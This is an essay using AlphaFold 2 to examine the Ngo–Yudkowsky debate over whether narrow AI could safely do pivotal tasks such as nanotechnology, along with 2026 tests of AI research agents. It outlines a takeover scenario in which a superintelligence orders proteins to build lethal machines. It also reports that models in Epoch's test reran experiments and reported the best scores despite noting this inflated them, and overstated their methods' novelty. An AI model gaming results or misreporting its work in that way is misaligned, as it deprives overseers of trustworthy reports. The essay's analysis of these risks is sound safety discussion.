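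Ngo suggested using AI to make faster progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He had used nanotechnology as an example of something lethally dangerous but still less dangerous than the alternatives.

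Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI publishes in a revised version, argues that it isn't enough for an AI to be safe because it is weak. Its example is a sponge, which does nothing dangerous but also won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky had made the same point to Ngo, who was wondering about an AI that gives only short, high-level plans. He offered Ngo a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is completely safe but leaves out everything that makes the job hard.

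The claim is easier to assess in symbols. Let D be the level of capability at which a badly aligned AI could kill everyone, and U the lowest level at which an AI could carry out a pivotal act. A system that is both harmless through weakness and strong enough to help can exist only if

U < D

*AGI Ruin* flatly denies this. Yudkowsky argues that the people who need stopping are about as capable as the people trying to stop them, and do not want to be stopped. He thought that only a system able to work out things its makers could not would be enough to stop them, and that no such system would be weak enough to be harmless. AlphaFold 2 is well below D, the level at which a system becomes dangerous, but nobody suggests that it reaches U, the level needed for tasks that would change the world. Its safety therefore does not show which of the two levels is lower.

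This framing treats capability as one number, which describes a narrow system like AlphaFold 2 badly. Ngo is in effect asking whether a system could be far better than people at molecular engineering and still far worse at understanding people.

Yudkowsky's answer was "Perhaps, but not by default". He imagined an AI that built nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, with a set of specialised abilities and no general capacity to learn new subjects. He objected that no animal ever evolved to smelt iron and make itself claws, though iron claws would be useful, which suggests that specialised abilities reach their limits early. But he also noted that computers play chess and no animal does, so comparisons with animals are not generally reliable. Ngo replied that animals had to manage alone, whereas people can fill in the gaps for an AI that isn't very general. AlphaFold 2 supports Ngo's point,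 because it is valuable even though experimenters had to supply its data and biologists have to decide what to use it for.

### Where the two tasks differ

Nobody in the 2021 conversations drew up a full comparison. Parts of one came out in a later exchange, published in February 2022, when Ngo asked what inventing nanotechnology would actually involve. With what DeepMind needed to build AlphaFold 2, they give roughly this:

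| | Predicting a protein's structure | Designing a nanosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | About 170,000 measured structures by late 2020 | Hardly any outside living cells |
| Checking an answer | Compare it with a measured structure | Build the machine and test it |
| Simulation | Very expensive, but learning from examples made it unnecessary | Very expensive, with few examples to learn from instead |
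| Specification | A sequence goes in and coordinates come out | A goal, from which someone has to work out the parts |
| Concepts | Mostly in place before training | Many still to invent |
| Contact with people | None | Depends on what the machines are for |

The shortage of examples probably matters most. DeepMind could let AlphaFold 2 make millions of mistakes because each one took only a little computing. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that nobody could carry out a million training runs of failing to build nanotechnology. The ability to build it would have to come from training on tasks that are easier to repeat and then carry over to conditions the training never covered, which is what he means by deep problem-solving.

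The row on simulation supports Yudkowsky less than it appears to. In the later conversation, he and Ngo discussed what a narrow system could do without enough data, and Yudkowsky called simulation of nanosystems "impossibly expensive". But simulating the physics of a folding protein was also very hard, and AlphaFold 2 avoided this by learning from measured structures. So the difficulty of simulating a task is a serious obstacle only when the task also lacks examples to learn from.

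Ngo suggested that people would find clever ways around this, such as training a second narrow system to make up for the missing simulations. Yudkowsky replied that this is circular, because if there aren't enough samples to train an AI on the task, there aren't enough to train another AI to produce more samples. That is true when there is almost no data, but it is too strong as a general rule. AlphaFold 2 became more accurate when DeepMind trained it partly on its own confident predictions. Chemists also train networks on precise calculations for small groups of atoms and apply them to larger ones. Both methods get much more use out of limited good data, but neither helps much with effects that appear only in a complete machine of a kind nobody has built.

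Checking is the other large difference. Unlike a protein in CASP, a proposed nanomachine has no measured answer waiting for it, and its errors accumulate. Take a design with n parts, and say that the designer's prediction for each part is right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole design works at the first attempt with probability

pⁿ

If each of 100 parts independently has a 0.95 probability of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.6%. If the probability is 0.999, the chance is about 90%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why accuracy that would satisfy a structural biologist might be far too low for an engineer who gets one try.

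With repeated tests, the engineer can find the bad parts and replace them. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that even a superintelligence would need such tests, because experiments unrelated to nanotechnology don't supply the missing data. If so, people who controlled the laboratories could hold the technology back for years and study very capable AIs in the meantime. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that an AI would need time for physical tests, but predicts that they would slow a superintelligence only a little. Either way, AlphaFold 2 can't run the tests or learn from one that fails.

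*AGI Ruin* argues that people can't check a design by reading it if the design is powerful enough to be pivotal, because an AI whose plan you can follow completely is weaker than you are in that field. I think this goes too far for many engineering problems, where finding an answer is much harder than testing one. A designed protein, for example, may take enormous effort to find but only a week to test. The argument is stronger for a complete nanosystem, because testing the separate parts in a sealed chamber might not reveal what the whole system would do outside it.

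AlphaFold 2's task is more fully specified than "assemble yourself into a computer". AlphaFold 2 always does the same job, and most proteins have one main structure to find. Building the computer leaves open which parts to use, how they join and what should happen when one breaks. It also requires concepts that don't exist yet. Yudkowsky expected the finished result to look like a corrected version of *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical study of molecular machinery. Ngo concluded that something like AlphaFold does only a very small part of this work. Yudkowsky agreed and said this was why DeepMind "did not take over the world last year".

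They disagreed more about whether an AI that could invent nanotechnology would learn about people. Yudkowsky asked why such a powerful system would fail to notice that the world contains humans. Ngo had earlier proposed measuring the risk by comparing the reward an AI training in nanoengineering would gain from starting to model humans with the reward it would gain from getting better at nanoengineering. By that measure, AlphaFold 2 would have gained nothing from learning about people, because its score depended on where the atoms were. Yudkowsky objected that evolution had never rewarded humans for nuclear physics either, and Ngo again pointed to the genetic bottleneck.

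Ngo's example of a nanosystem, a molecular computer that assembles itself in a flask, could be designed without considering anyone's motives. In this respect it is much closer to protein folding than Yudkowsky's example of machines that spread through the world to melt GPUs. Those machines would have to work in a complicated environment full of people who might try to stop them.

Ngo found the case for a large gap "fairly persuasive". Thinking about nanotechnology made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence will bring an abrupt jump. It also made him expect general AI to take longer, which would leave more time to do interesting things with narrow systems. He wasn't sure how much of the effect came from a feeling that intelligence is magic.

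### The miracle Yudkowsky allowed for

On 8 September Yudkowsky also suggested how the narrow nanoengineer, which he counted among the more plausible "miracles", might arise. Gradient descent might produce a system that memorises a vast number of shallow patterns, which overlap and combine into larger structures. Such a system could design nanosystems and understand its engineering goal without learning about people.

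He immediately said his model did not predict it. In his view, people whose model predicts they will die should not start believing in a particular miracle, but should stay ready for any miracle, including one they haven't thought of, because the future is often surprising.

Ngo misunderstood "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability. When they next talked, Yudkowsky explained that such unlikely events are no use in planning. Ngo asked how likely he thought it was that a miracle in his sense would save humanity, and Yudkowsky would say only that it was less than 10%. He was this pessimistic in large part because he believed people were unprepared to use a miracle if one arrived. He also said that an event could be a miracle to him but not to Ngo, because his model ruled out something that Ngo's did not.

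AlphaFold 2 is a small instance of what he described. A network trained by gradient descent solved a problem in molecular science without learning anything about people. In the later conversation he acknowledged that, in general, the tasks AI reaches sooner than expected are those that turn out to need only shallow thinking. He thought nanotechnology was unlikely to be one of them. He said his reaction would be "What?" if trillions of thoughts too shallow to involve noticing humans turned out to be enough to build it.

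### Two strawberries

Yudkowsky gives another example of the kind of power and control he has in mind. Soares describes it in *A central AI alignment problem* as getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate and then do nothing else.

Each part of the task tests something different. Copying the cells requires great capability. If the AI copies a strawberry rather than something else, its makers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, they have shown either that it accepts limits and correction or that it understands very well what people mean by doing nothing.

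Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present biology. Growers already produce genetically identical strawberry plants from runners, which take root as clones, but the fruit still differs because the same genes don't put every cell in the same place. Someone would have to record an enormous number of cells in one berry, then grow or place matching ones before the fruit spoiled. AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many of the proteins involved, but those shapes don't determine where the cells go.

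AlphaFold 2 does well on the other two parts, since it predicts the structure its user asks for and then stops. But stopping is easy for a system that lacks the power to do the strawberry task. The task is hard because it requires power and restraint together, and AlphaFold 2 has never had to combine them.

The task may be a poor measure of safety, though. An AI that cared about people might object to copying fruit and then standing idle while people it could have saved died, so failing the task would not prove that it was dangerous. The task works better as a measure of how far structure prediction is from the engineering Yudkowsky wanted, because it needs no argument about politics or about whether the kind of nanomachines Drexler imagined are possible.

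### Could something less dramatic be enough?

Ngo's more basic complaint about all these examples, made on 5 September, was that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". It assumes that the world ends unless somebody performs one huge feat, so anything that would only make disaster somewhat less likely, or give people more time, counts as useless. Yudkowsky offered to discuss this, since he thought many people were optimistic because they expected less dangerous uses of AI to be enough. Ngo chose to work within the framing for the time being.

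He did suggest two milder acts. One was to monitor every project that might build dangerous AI, closely enough that the United States and China could work together without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. The other was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would persuade the most important decision-makers to slow down.

Yudkowsky rejected both. He argued that monitoring at the level countries would accept would fail once the knowledge spread, and that anything stricter was politically unrealistic. He also said the AI contributed little to that plan, and asked why people hadn't already carried it out. He thought arguments powerful enough to move governments would require superhuman manipulation, which was about the worst domain in which to try to make an AI safe.

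His second reply seems too quick. A demonstration can persuade people without manipulating them, because it is true and easy to repeat. His first reply depends on a forecast about governments, and neither man claimed much expertise there. Ngo said he would rather discuss cognition than geopolitics. Yudkowsky doubted that any political outcome would be better than every precedent, and cited the response to Covid-19.

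Ngo returned to the subject in the later conversation, using nuclear weapons as an example. He thought that if someone in the 1930s had described the next 80 years to Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky would have called the story "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. But he said they lack the temptation of AI, which he compared to a machine that produces more gold the higher its owners turn it up, until it ignites the atmosphere at some unmarked setting. If AI lacked that temptation and its dangerous settings were clearly labeled, he could believe that governments controlling all the training chips might contain it for seven years.

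Soares saw two main disagreements. One was whether general problem-solving makes AI suddenly frightening. The other was how easily politics, or AI that isn't frightening, could end the period of greatest danger. AlphaFold 2 has almost no bearing on the second. Even if Ngo is right that milder acts would be enough, a protein structure does not help inspectors find a hidden data centre or help anyone convince a president. To make his case, Ngo would need other narrow systems that are useful for monitoring or for studying AI itself.

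### AlphaFold as a sign of danger

Yudkowsky has also used AlphaFold 2 in the opposite direction. In *AGI Ruin*, he sketches how a superintelligence could kill everyone by ordering proteins from commercial laboratories and persuading someone to mix them. The proteins would form a tiny factory that builds deadlier machines. He notes in parentheses that "wise-sounding critics" used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. He writes that he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, "for some odd reason".

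The September transcript contains an earlier, milder version. Yudkowsky had just told Ngo that a safe nanoengineer would not come about by default. To explain how he could know this, he compared it to knowing in 2008 that superintelligences would be able to solve protein folding on the way to nanotechnology, which some people had questioned. He immediately added that the protein folding claim had been easier to be sure of, and that he had not foreseen that such a limited system would solve it so early. *AGI Ruin* leaves out both qualifications, but its point is narrower, because it only answers one old objection.

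AlphaFold 2 is a nearly conclusive answer to that objection. If a narrow system trained with modest computing power can predict most protein structures, a superintelligence with similar computers can too. Yudkowsky has since said that in 2008 structure prediction seemed to him the hardest step on the route. He therefore claimed only that a superintelligence could choose special proteins that fold in unusually predictable ways. AlphaFold 2 did better than that, because it works on proteins that nobody chose for being easy to predict.

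Yudkowsky calls AlphaFold safe and thinks a stronger system of the same kind would still be too weak. He doesn't call AlphaFold irrelevant to hopes for safe AI in either text. His two claims are consistent, because a weak system's success at a task implies that a stronger system could do it, but not that the weak system could do a harder task.

But the evidence should count on both sides. Imagine that the route to nanotechnology has four steps, of which protein structure is one. In 2008, a sceptic might have given a superintelligence an even chance of managing each step and a narrow system a one-in-ten chance, with every step independent. AlphaFold 2 then makes the first step certain for both:

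| Route | Before AlphaFold 2 | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 0.5⁴ = 1 in 16 | 0.5³ = 1 in 8 | 2 times |
| Narrow systems | 0.1⁴ = 1 in 10,000 | 0.1³ = 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the step looked harder for narrow systems beforehand. AlphaFold 2 raised the probability of the safe route by a larger factor than that of the dangerous one, though the safe route still looked unlikely to anyone who had thought so before. People who cite AlphaFold 2 only as proof that superintelligence is dangerous leave out that it also made the safe route more likely.

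Even if Yudkowsky was right that structure prediction was the hardest step, narrow systems could still find the later steps harder, because the order of difficulty can differ from one kind of system to another. Structure prediction had a large archive of solved cases for a network to learn from. The later steps might be easier for a mind that can reason from physics and plan experiments, but much harder for a network that has no such examples.

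### The real AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. It replaces AlphaFold 2's Evoformer with simpler blocks and produces coordinates by diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the randomness in steps. In a test on 428 pairs of a protein and a small molecule, it placed the small molecule within 2 Å of its true position about three quarters of the time. Older docking programs did worse even when given the protein's measured structure.

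AlphaFold 2 was weakest on proteins whose shape depends on contact with different proteins. This matters for nanotechnology, because molecular machines work by touching one another. AlphaFold 3 predicts many such contacts better, but it makes other mistakes. In one test, about 4% of its predictions gave a molecule the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. It can also predict an ordered structure for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. And it generally predicts a single static structure, whereas an engineer designing a molecular motor needs to know how the parts move.

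Yudkowsky was right that his hypothetical successor to AlphaFold 2 would be safe. AlphaFold 3 is just as narrow and no more likely to act on its own. It also fell far short of nanotechnology, as he had expected, but this only weakly supports his view because DeepMind did not build it for that purpose.

In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads scientific work at Google DeepMind, counts protein folding as a grand challenge that AI has solved. Kohli describes such challenges as "root node" bottlenecks, problems whose solution opens up many others. This standard of usefulness is very different from that of a pivotal act, because a tool can speed up thousands of biology projects without helping to stop any dangerous AI.

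"Solved" is a fair description of structure prediction for ordinary single proteins, but prediction is less dependable for RNA, for antibodies bound to their targets and for proteins that switch between several shapes. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, predicts structures and also estimates how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein. Other programs design new proteins to fit a chosen target, and general-purpose models have begun to do this too.

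A protein designed to stick to a chosen target is a working molecular part, so these programs have moved some way from prediction towards engineering. A person still chooses the target, and a laboratory can test the result in a dish. A self-assembling computer would need many different parts that move into place, pass signals and keep working when some fail. Yudkowsky's machines would also have to copy themselves in the open air, find every GPU and leave everything else alone.

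## Does AlphaFold tell us anything about open-ended research?

In open-ended research, people have to invent the questions, concepts and tests themselves. In the conversation published in February 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that something like AlphaFold does very little of the work of inventing nanotechnology. Ngo's reason was that it can't generate new abstract concepts that are powerful enough. Yudkowsky added that it also lacks the machinery to invent such concepts or use them.

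People can supply missing concepts, as DeepMind did when it built some geometry into AlphaFold 2's network, but they can't supply the ability to invent concepts in the same way. AlphaFold 2 outputs only coordinates and estimates of their reliability, so it can't state a new idea. If training had somehow produced a useful new concept of why proteins change shape, it would remain unlabelled among the network's parameters until a person found it and thought of a use for it.

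### The steps Yudkowsky thought research needs

Ngo asked which cognitive steps inventing nanotechnology would take. Yudkowsky gave some answers that he hoped were too vague to help AI developers:

- thinking outside the box
- throwing away generalisations that governed earlier answers, and even earlier questions
- inventing new ways to represent the questions
- working out which questions to ask, and planning how to answer them
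- doing all this in unfamiliar domains, where a billion simulated training examples would cost too much

AlphaFold 2 is a narrow system that does no open-ended research when a biologist runs it, but people did open-ended research to build it. Structure prediction had looked like a physics problem, and researchers got further by treating it partly as a problem about evolution. DeepMind's team also dropped the natural assumption that a protein chain must stay connected while the network moves its pieces around. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, calls AlphaFold 2 a prototype for how AI may affect discovery. That is reasonable if the prototype includes the team that built the network, because the network alone is a prototype for only one step of discovery.

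Ngo wondered whether new concepts matter so much to engineering. He suggested that the deep principles governing engines weren't very important for building early ones. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines didn't work until people had the mathematics of heat, and Ngo didn't dispute this, though he could have. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines. Measurements of heat did help James Watt make the engine far more efficient in the 1760s. But the first useful engines came largely from tinkering, which worked because a builder could watch a piston leak and try again the next day. Tinkering is much harder with molecular machines, so Yudkowsky's conclusion may still be right about them.

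### Why science is harder to make safe than mathematics

In their September debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky identified three things that make science "significantly thornier" than theorem proving: people have to judge the results, the scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, and the scientist has to choose experiments. These apply to AlphaFold 2 to very different degrees.

When people have to judge a system's work, the system can gain from learning what convinces them. AlphaFold 2 largely avoids this problem because experimenters can compare its predictions with measured structures. As for hypotheses, Ngo saw modelling the real world as a matter of degree and thought an AI might solve scientific problems without knowing that it was an AI or that anyone was training it.

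Choosing experiments is the part most clearly missing from AlphaFold 2. A good experiment is one whose result will distinguish between hypotheses, and there is a standard way to measure this:

information gained = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the result

Suppose an enzyme stops working at 60 °C, and a biologist thinks it equally likely that the protein unfolds or that it loses a calcium ion it needs. She has one bit of uncertainty about the cause. Heating the enzyme again to confirm that it stops working wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, since both hypotheses predict the same result. Adding extra calcium would reduce it by about 0.53 bits on average, if calcium would rescue the enzyme 90% of the time when calcium loss is the problem and 10% of the time when it isn't.

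Finding the best experiment has the same form as the search Yudkowsky worried about, S(R(x)). Here x is the experimental set-up, R gives what each hypothesis predicts, and S is the expected information. Ngo replied that science needs far less influence on the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky thought the amount of influence mattered less than the facilities needed to have it. Making a single mRNA vaccine in the 16th century, he said, would be nearly as hard as making a huge number of them.

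The comparison works for an AI that devises experiments from scratch, but it works badly for the programs chemists already use to choose the next temperature or catalyst from a fixed list. These programs maximise information or yield over a few hundred options, which requires no general understanding of cause and effect. Yudkowsky himself allowed for an intermediate system that reasons about causes in only one preprogrammed domain. But someone has to decide which options the chemists' programs consider, and that is much of the work in open-ended research.

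### An enzyme project from question to result

A made-up example shows how much of a research project AlphaFold 2 covers. Suppose a recycling company wants an enzyme that breaks down PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. PET softens at around 70 °C, which makes it easier for an enzyme to attack, but many enzymes unfold at that temperature.

| Step | In this project | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
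| Choose a question | Decide that an enzyme is a promising way to recycle PET | People |
| Set a target | Ask for 90% of the plastic to break down within ten hours at 70 °C | People |
| Find candidates | Search databases for relatives of enzymes known to cut PET | Search programs, with people choosing where to look |
| **Predict the shapes** | Get a structure for each candidate | **AlphaFold 2** |
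| Form a hypothesis | Suspect that a loose loop makes the protein unfold | People, perhaps with help from a language model |
| Change the protein | Choose new amino acids that should hold the loop down | People or design programs |
| Test it | Make the proteins and measure how much plastic they break down | A laboratory |
| Respond to the result | Find that the enzyme survives the heat but sticks to the plastic, and ask a new question | People |

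AlphaFold 2's prediction also helps with the next steps, because it shows the biologists where the loop is. But AlphaFold 2 doesn't estimate the temperature at which the protein will unfold. If someone changes a single amino acid, it often predicts almost the same shape, even when the change would make the real protein unfold.

Say the project would take 36 months without AlphaFold 2, and 12 of those would go on measuring a structure. If structure takes up a fraction f of the time and becomes almost instant, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

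1 / (1 − f)

If f is one third, the maximum speedup is 1.5 times, however fast AlphaFold becomes. The formula leaves out another benefit, that the team can now look at 500 candidates instead of one. But if the laboratory can make and test 20 a week, 500 candidates will take nearly six months.

Some evidence suggests that this is happening across science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of the surveyed scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists use specialised models for predictions in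 their own field and language models for analysis, coding and writing, so the two kinds of AI complement each other.

These are scientists' own reports, from a study that Google largely ran. A growing backlog also doesn't prove that testing has become slower, since AI may just be helping people think of more hypotheses. Still, the backlog fits the enzyme project well. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery is still limited by the kinds of task that AI may not yet do well. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI isn't helping as much in the laboratory.

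General-purpose AI has begun to help choose research questions, which AlphaFold 2 never does. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

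### Can one narrow system make up for another's lack of data?

Yudkowsky objected to Ngo's idea of training a second narrow system to make up for missing simulations. He argued that when tests are too expensive to supply more samples, the shortage that stops people from training the first AI also stops them from training a second one to fill the gap.

Information theory has a result much like this, the data-processing inequality. Let W be the facts about how some class of machines behaves, D the data people have about them, and G anything a model generates from D alone. Then

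I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However clever the model is, its output can't contain more information about the machines than the data did.

The rule covers only what comes "from D alone", which leaves room for Ngo's argument. AlphaFold 2 improved by training on its own predictions without breaking the rule, because those predictions were for additional sequences, and each sequence and its evolutionary relatives came from nature. The extra training brought in new information about proteins without any new measured structures. A closed loop of models training on each other's output would have no such source of new information.

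The inequality also measures only information, not the computation needed to extract it. In principle, the known laws of quantum mechanics already determine how a molecular machine would behave, but people lack the computing power to work it out for a whole machine. A narrow network that reduced the computation would help. So Yudkowsky's argument counts against a second model trained on the same scarce samples, but it doesn't rule out one that draws on physics, related data or a cheaper kind of test. Nobody has shown that those sources would be enough for complete nanosystems, and somebody would still have to pay for the expensive tests.

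### Effort or insight?

Later in the conversation, Ngo described two models of discovery. In one, scientists must actively pursue their goals, deciding which hypotheses to consider and how to test them. In the other, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern matching that has little to do with their consequences in the world. If the second model is right, people might build a system that has the insights without caring about those consequences.

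Yudkowsky replied that the effort model was true and the insight model false. He compared discovery to a watch, whose second and minute hands share a battery and a timing mechanism, though someone who can't see inside might think they move for unconnected reasons. He said that flashes of insight come to people who were looking in nonrandom places. Even people who follow pure intuition are using intuition trained by past successes and failures, much as an adult can walk without planning each step because they learned as a baby by falling over.

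Ngo thought the effort model was probably closer to the truth for human scientists, but suspected this was partly because evolution had done so little to prepare people for science. In sport, which uses abilities that evolution shaped, a coach can tell a player what to practise, but most of the improvement comes from the player's intuitions adjusting during practice.

AlphaFold 2 fits the coach and player analogy well. DeepMind chose the data and the measure of error, and the network improved through millions of corrections until it could find structures that no person could work out. Yudkowsky's point about trained intuition applies too, since training shaped everything the network does. But training doesn't by itself give a system goals or make its skill dangerous. AlphaFold 2 can't show whether pattern matching could also do the coach's job.

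### Could AI without general intelligence out-research an ordinary person?

Ngo had argued that the limit of narrow AI's research ability was unlikely to fall in the small gap between a village idiot and Einstein. In the later conversation, Yudkowsky objected that the stereotypical village idiot has a damaged mind with particular parts missing. Ngo suggested someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence instead. Yudkowsky called that "super high" and thought GPT-3 was far below it. Ngo agreed about common sense but was much less sure about abstract scientific reasoning.

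As a test, Ngo proposed giving people an economics textbook for a month and then asking them and GPT-3 about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't match how GPT-3 had learned. He thought a fairer comparison would have the person read 1,000 arguments about inflation on Reddit, write some more, and be told whether they sounded real. Ngo then imagined a later GPT that could debate an economics professor competently. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new. He thought it could debate that well with points it had read on the internet and still be unable to do science, invent a handaxe or design nanotechnology.

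Yudkowsky held this view because he had a low opinion of much academic work. He thought that "publication factories" produce many plausible papers by rearranging scientific sentences, and that real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages. Ngo pointed out that, on this view, a narrow AI could write well-reviewed papers and this wouldn't be evidence against Yudkowsky. Ngo didn't think the position was unreasonable, but it made finding tests where their predictions differed harder.

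Yudkowsky also described science as a set of building blocks. Some steps are very shallow, many are of medium depth and a few are very deep, and science doesn't work until all the blocks are available. AlphaFold 2 fits awkwardly into the argument because scientists supply the blocks it lacks. With their help, it has contributed far more to biology than a typical person at the 10th percentile ever will, but it couldn't notice that a freezer had failed overnight and ruined the samples, as that person could. AlphaFold 2 has already out-researched that person if "out-research" means adding more to science, but not if it means carrying a project from question to answer, which AlphaFold 2 doesn't do at all.

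Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not write sound, correct science papers, and he largely doubted that GPT-5 would if it were only a bigger GPT-3. He also considered whether people might get such papers from shallow systems by any method within five years, perhaps by replacing one deep thought an hour with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute. He couldn't absolutely rule this out, but it would surprise him.

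### What happened when AI agents tried research

Those five years are about up, and researchers have now given AI agents several kinds of research to do. The agents have done best where people had already fixed a score. In one project at Anthropic, nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement they recovered:

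(result − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents had more working hours and were free to try new methods, but theirs was still an impressive result on a research problem.

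But a fixed score doesn't guarantee success. *ResearchGym* (2026) took published AI papers, withheld each paper's central method and asked an agent built on GPT-5 to beat the existing baselines. The agent did so in one run out of 15. That run also beat the human solution, so the agent was capable of excellent work but very unreliable.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, or 15% after allowing for how much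 it slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better results, even though they had written in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. If the variation between runs follows a normal distribution, the best of ten identical runs will, by chance alone, average about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical one. In their write-ups, the models also exaggerated how new their methods were. A researcher had to check everything before trusting any of it, which illustrates why Yudkowsky counted human judgement among the difficulties of science.

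The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but its version still performed worse than the original. The models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying one out.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the fixed score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data encounters unfamiliar conditions. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the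 other a 1.

This design avoids the problem Ngo had noticed, that good reviews wouldn't impress Yudkowsky. Somebody who has spent months on a question is much harder to fool with rearranged sentences than an ordinary reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues also distrust ordinary peer review, citing an experiment in which two committees at the same conference disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions.

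The agents completed all the engineering. They debugged computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers, though nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a forecast had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their first hypotheses were also good, and resembled the human authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial data, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and then stuck with a weak approach for days. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Whenever an AI reviewer rejected a draft, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

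These failures match Yudkowsky's list surprisingly closely. The agents could propose answers but were bad at discarding the assumptions behind them and at finding a better version of the question. The result also partly supports both of Ngo's models of discovery. Pattern matching seems to have been enough to produce interesting hypotheses, while testing them properly took the sustained, deliberate effort that Yudkowsky thought essential.

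Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that members of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They did repeat one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have since released stronger models, so the grades describe agents as of mid-2026.

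Arranged by how much people had settled beforehand, the results look like this:

| Task | What people settled beforehand | What the AI had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | The question, the kind of answer and the score | The structure | Close to experimental accuracy |
| Anthropic's training problem | The question and the score | A method | 0.97, against 0.23 for two researchers |
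| Owen and Bye's test | The goal, a strong baseline and the score | A new method | 15% of the human improvement at best |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | The question | The method, the evidence and when to stop | Two rejections |

The tasks differ in other ways too, so their order in the table proves little by itself. But AlphaFold 2 belongs at the top, and its success gives almost no information about the tasks at the bottom.

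The companies' own accounts are very different. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. In July, as Kirgis and colleagues note, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research staff log 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour.

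These claims don't contradict the two rejections. Much of AI development is writing code, running experiments and improving known measures, which agents do well. A few decisions about direction can also matter more than hundreds of smaller ones, and a percentage that counts them equally won't show this. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research. If little of it does, AI could greatly speed up its own development while still being poor at inventing questions.

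### From general agents back to narrow systems

All these 2026 tests used general agents built on language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about AlphaFold 2. A general agent's failure at a task doesn't show that a narrow system would fail too, since AlphaFold 2 predicted structures far better than any general-purpose AI of its time could. A general agent's success also wouldn't show that a narrow system could have done the task, because the agent might have relied on knowledge from many other fields or on its understanding of what its paper's readers wanted.

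The tests do show that the work itself requires good decisions about data and methods. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had wide knowledge, internet access and plenty of computing power, but they still chose poor data and stuck with bad approaches. Research that uses a narrow system requires the same decisions, and at present people make them. This is why the enzyme project can benefit from AlphaFold 2 even though the network has no judgement about enzymes.

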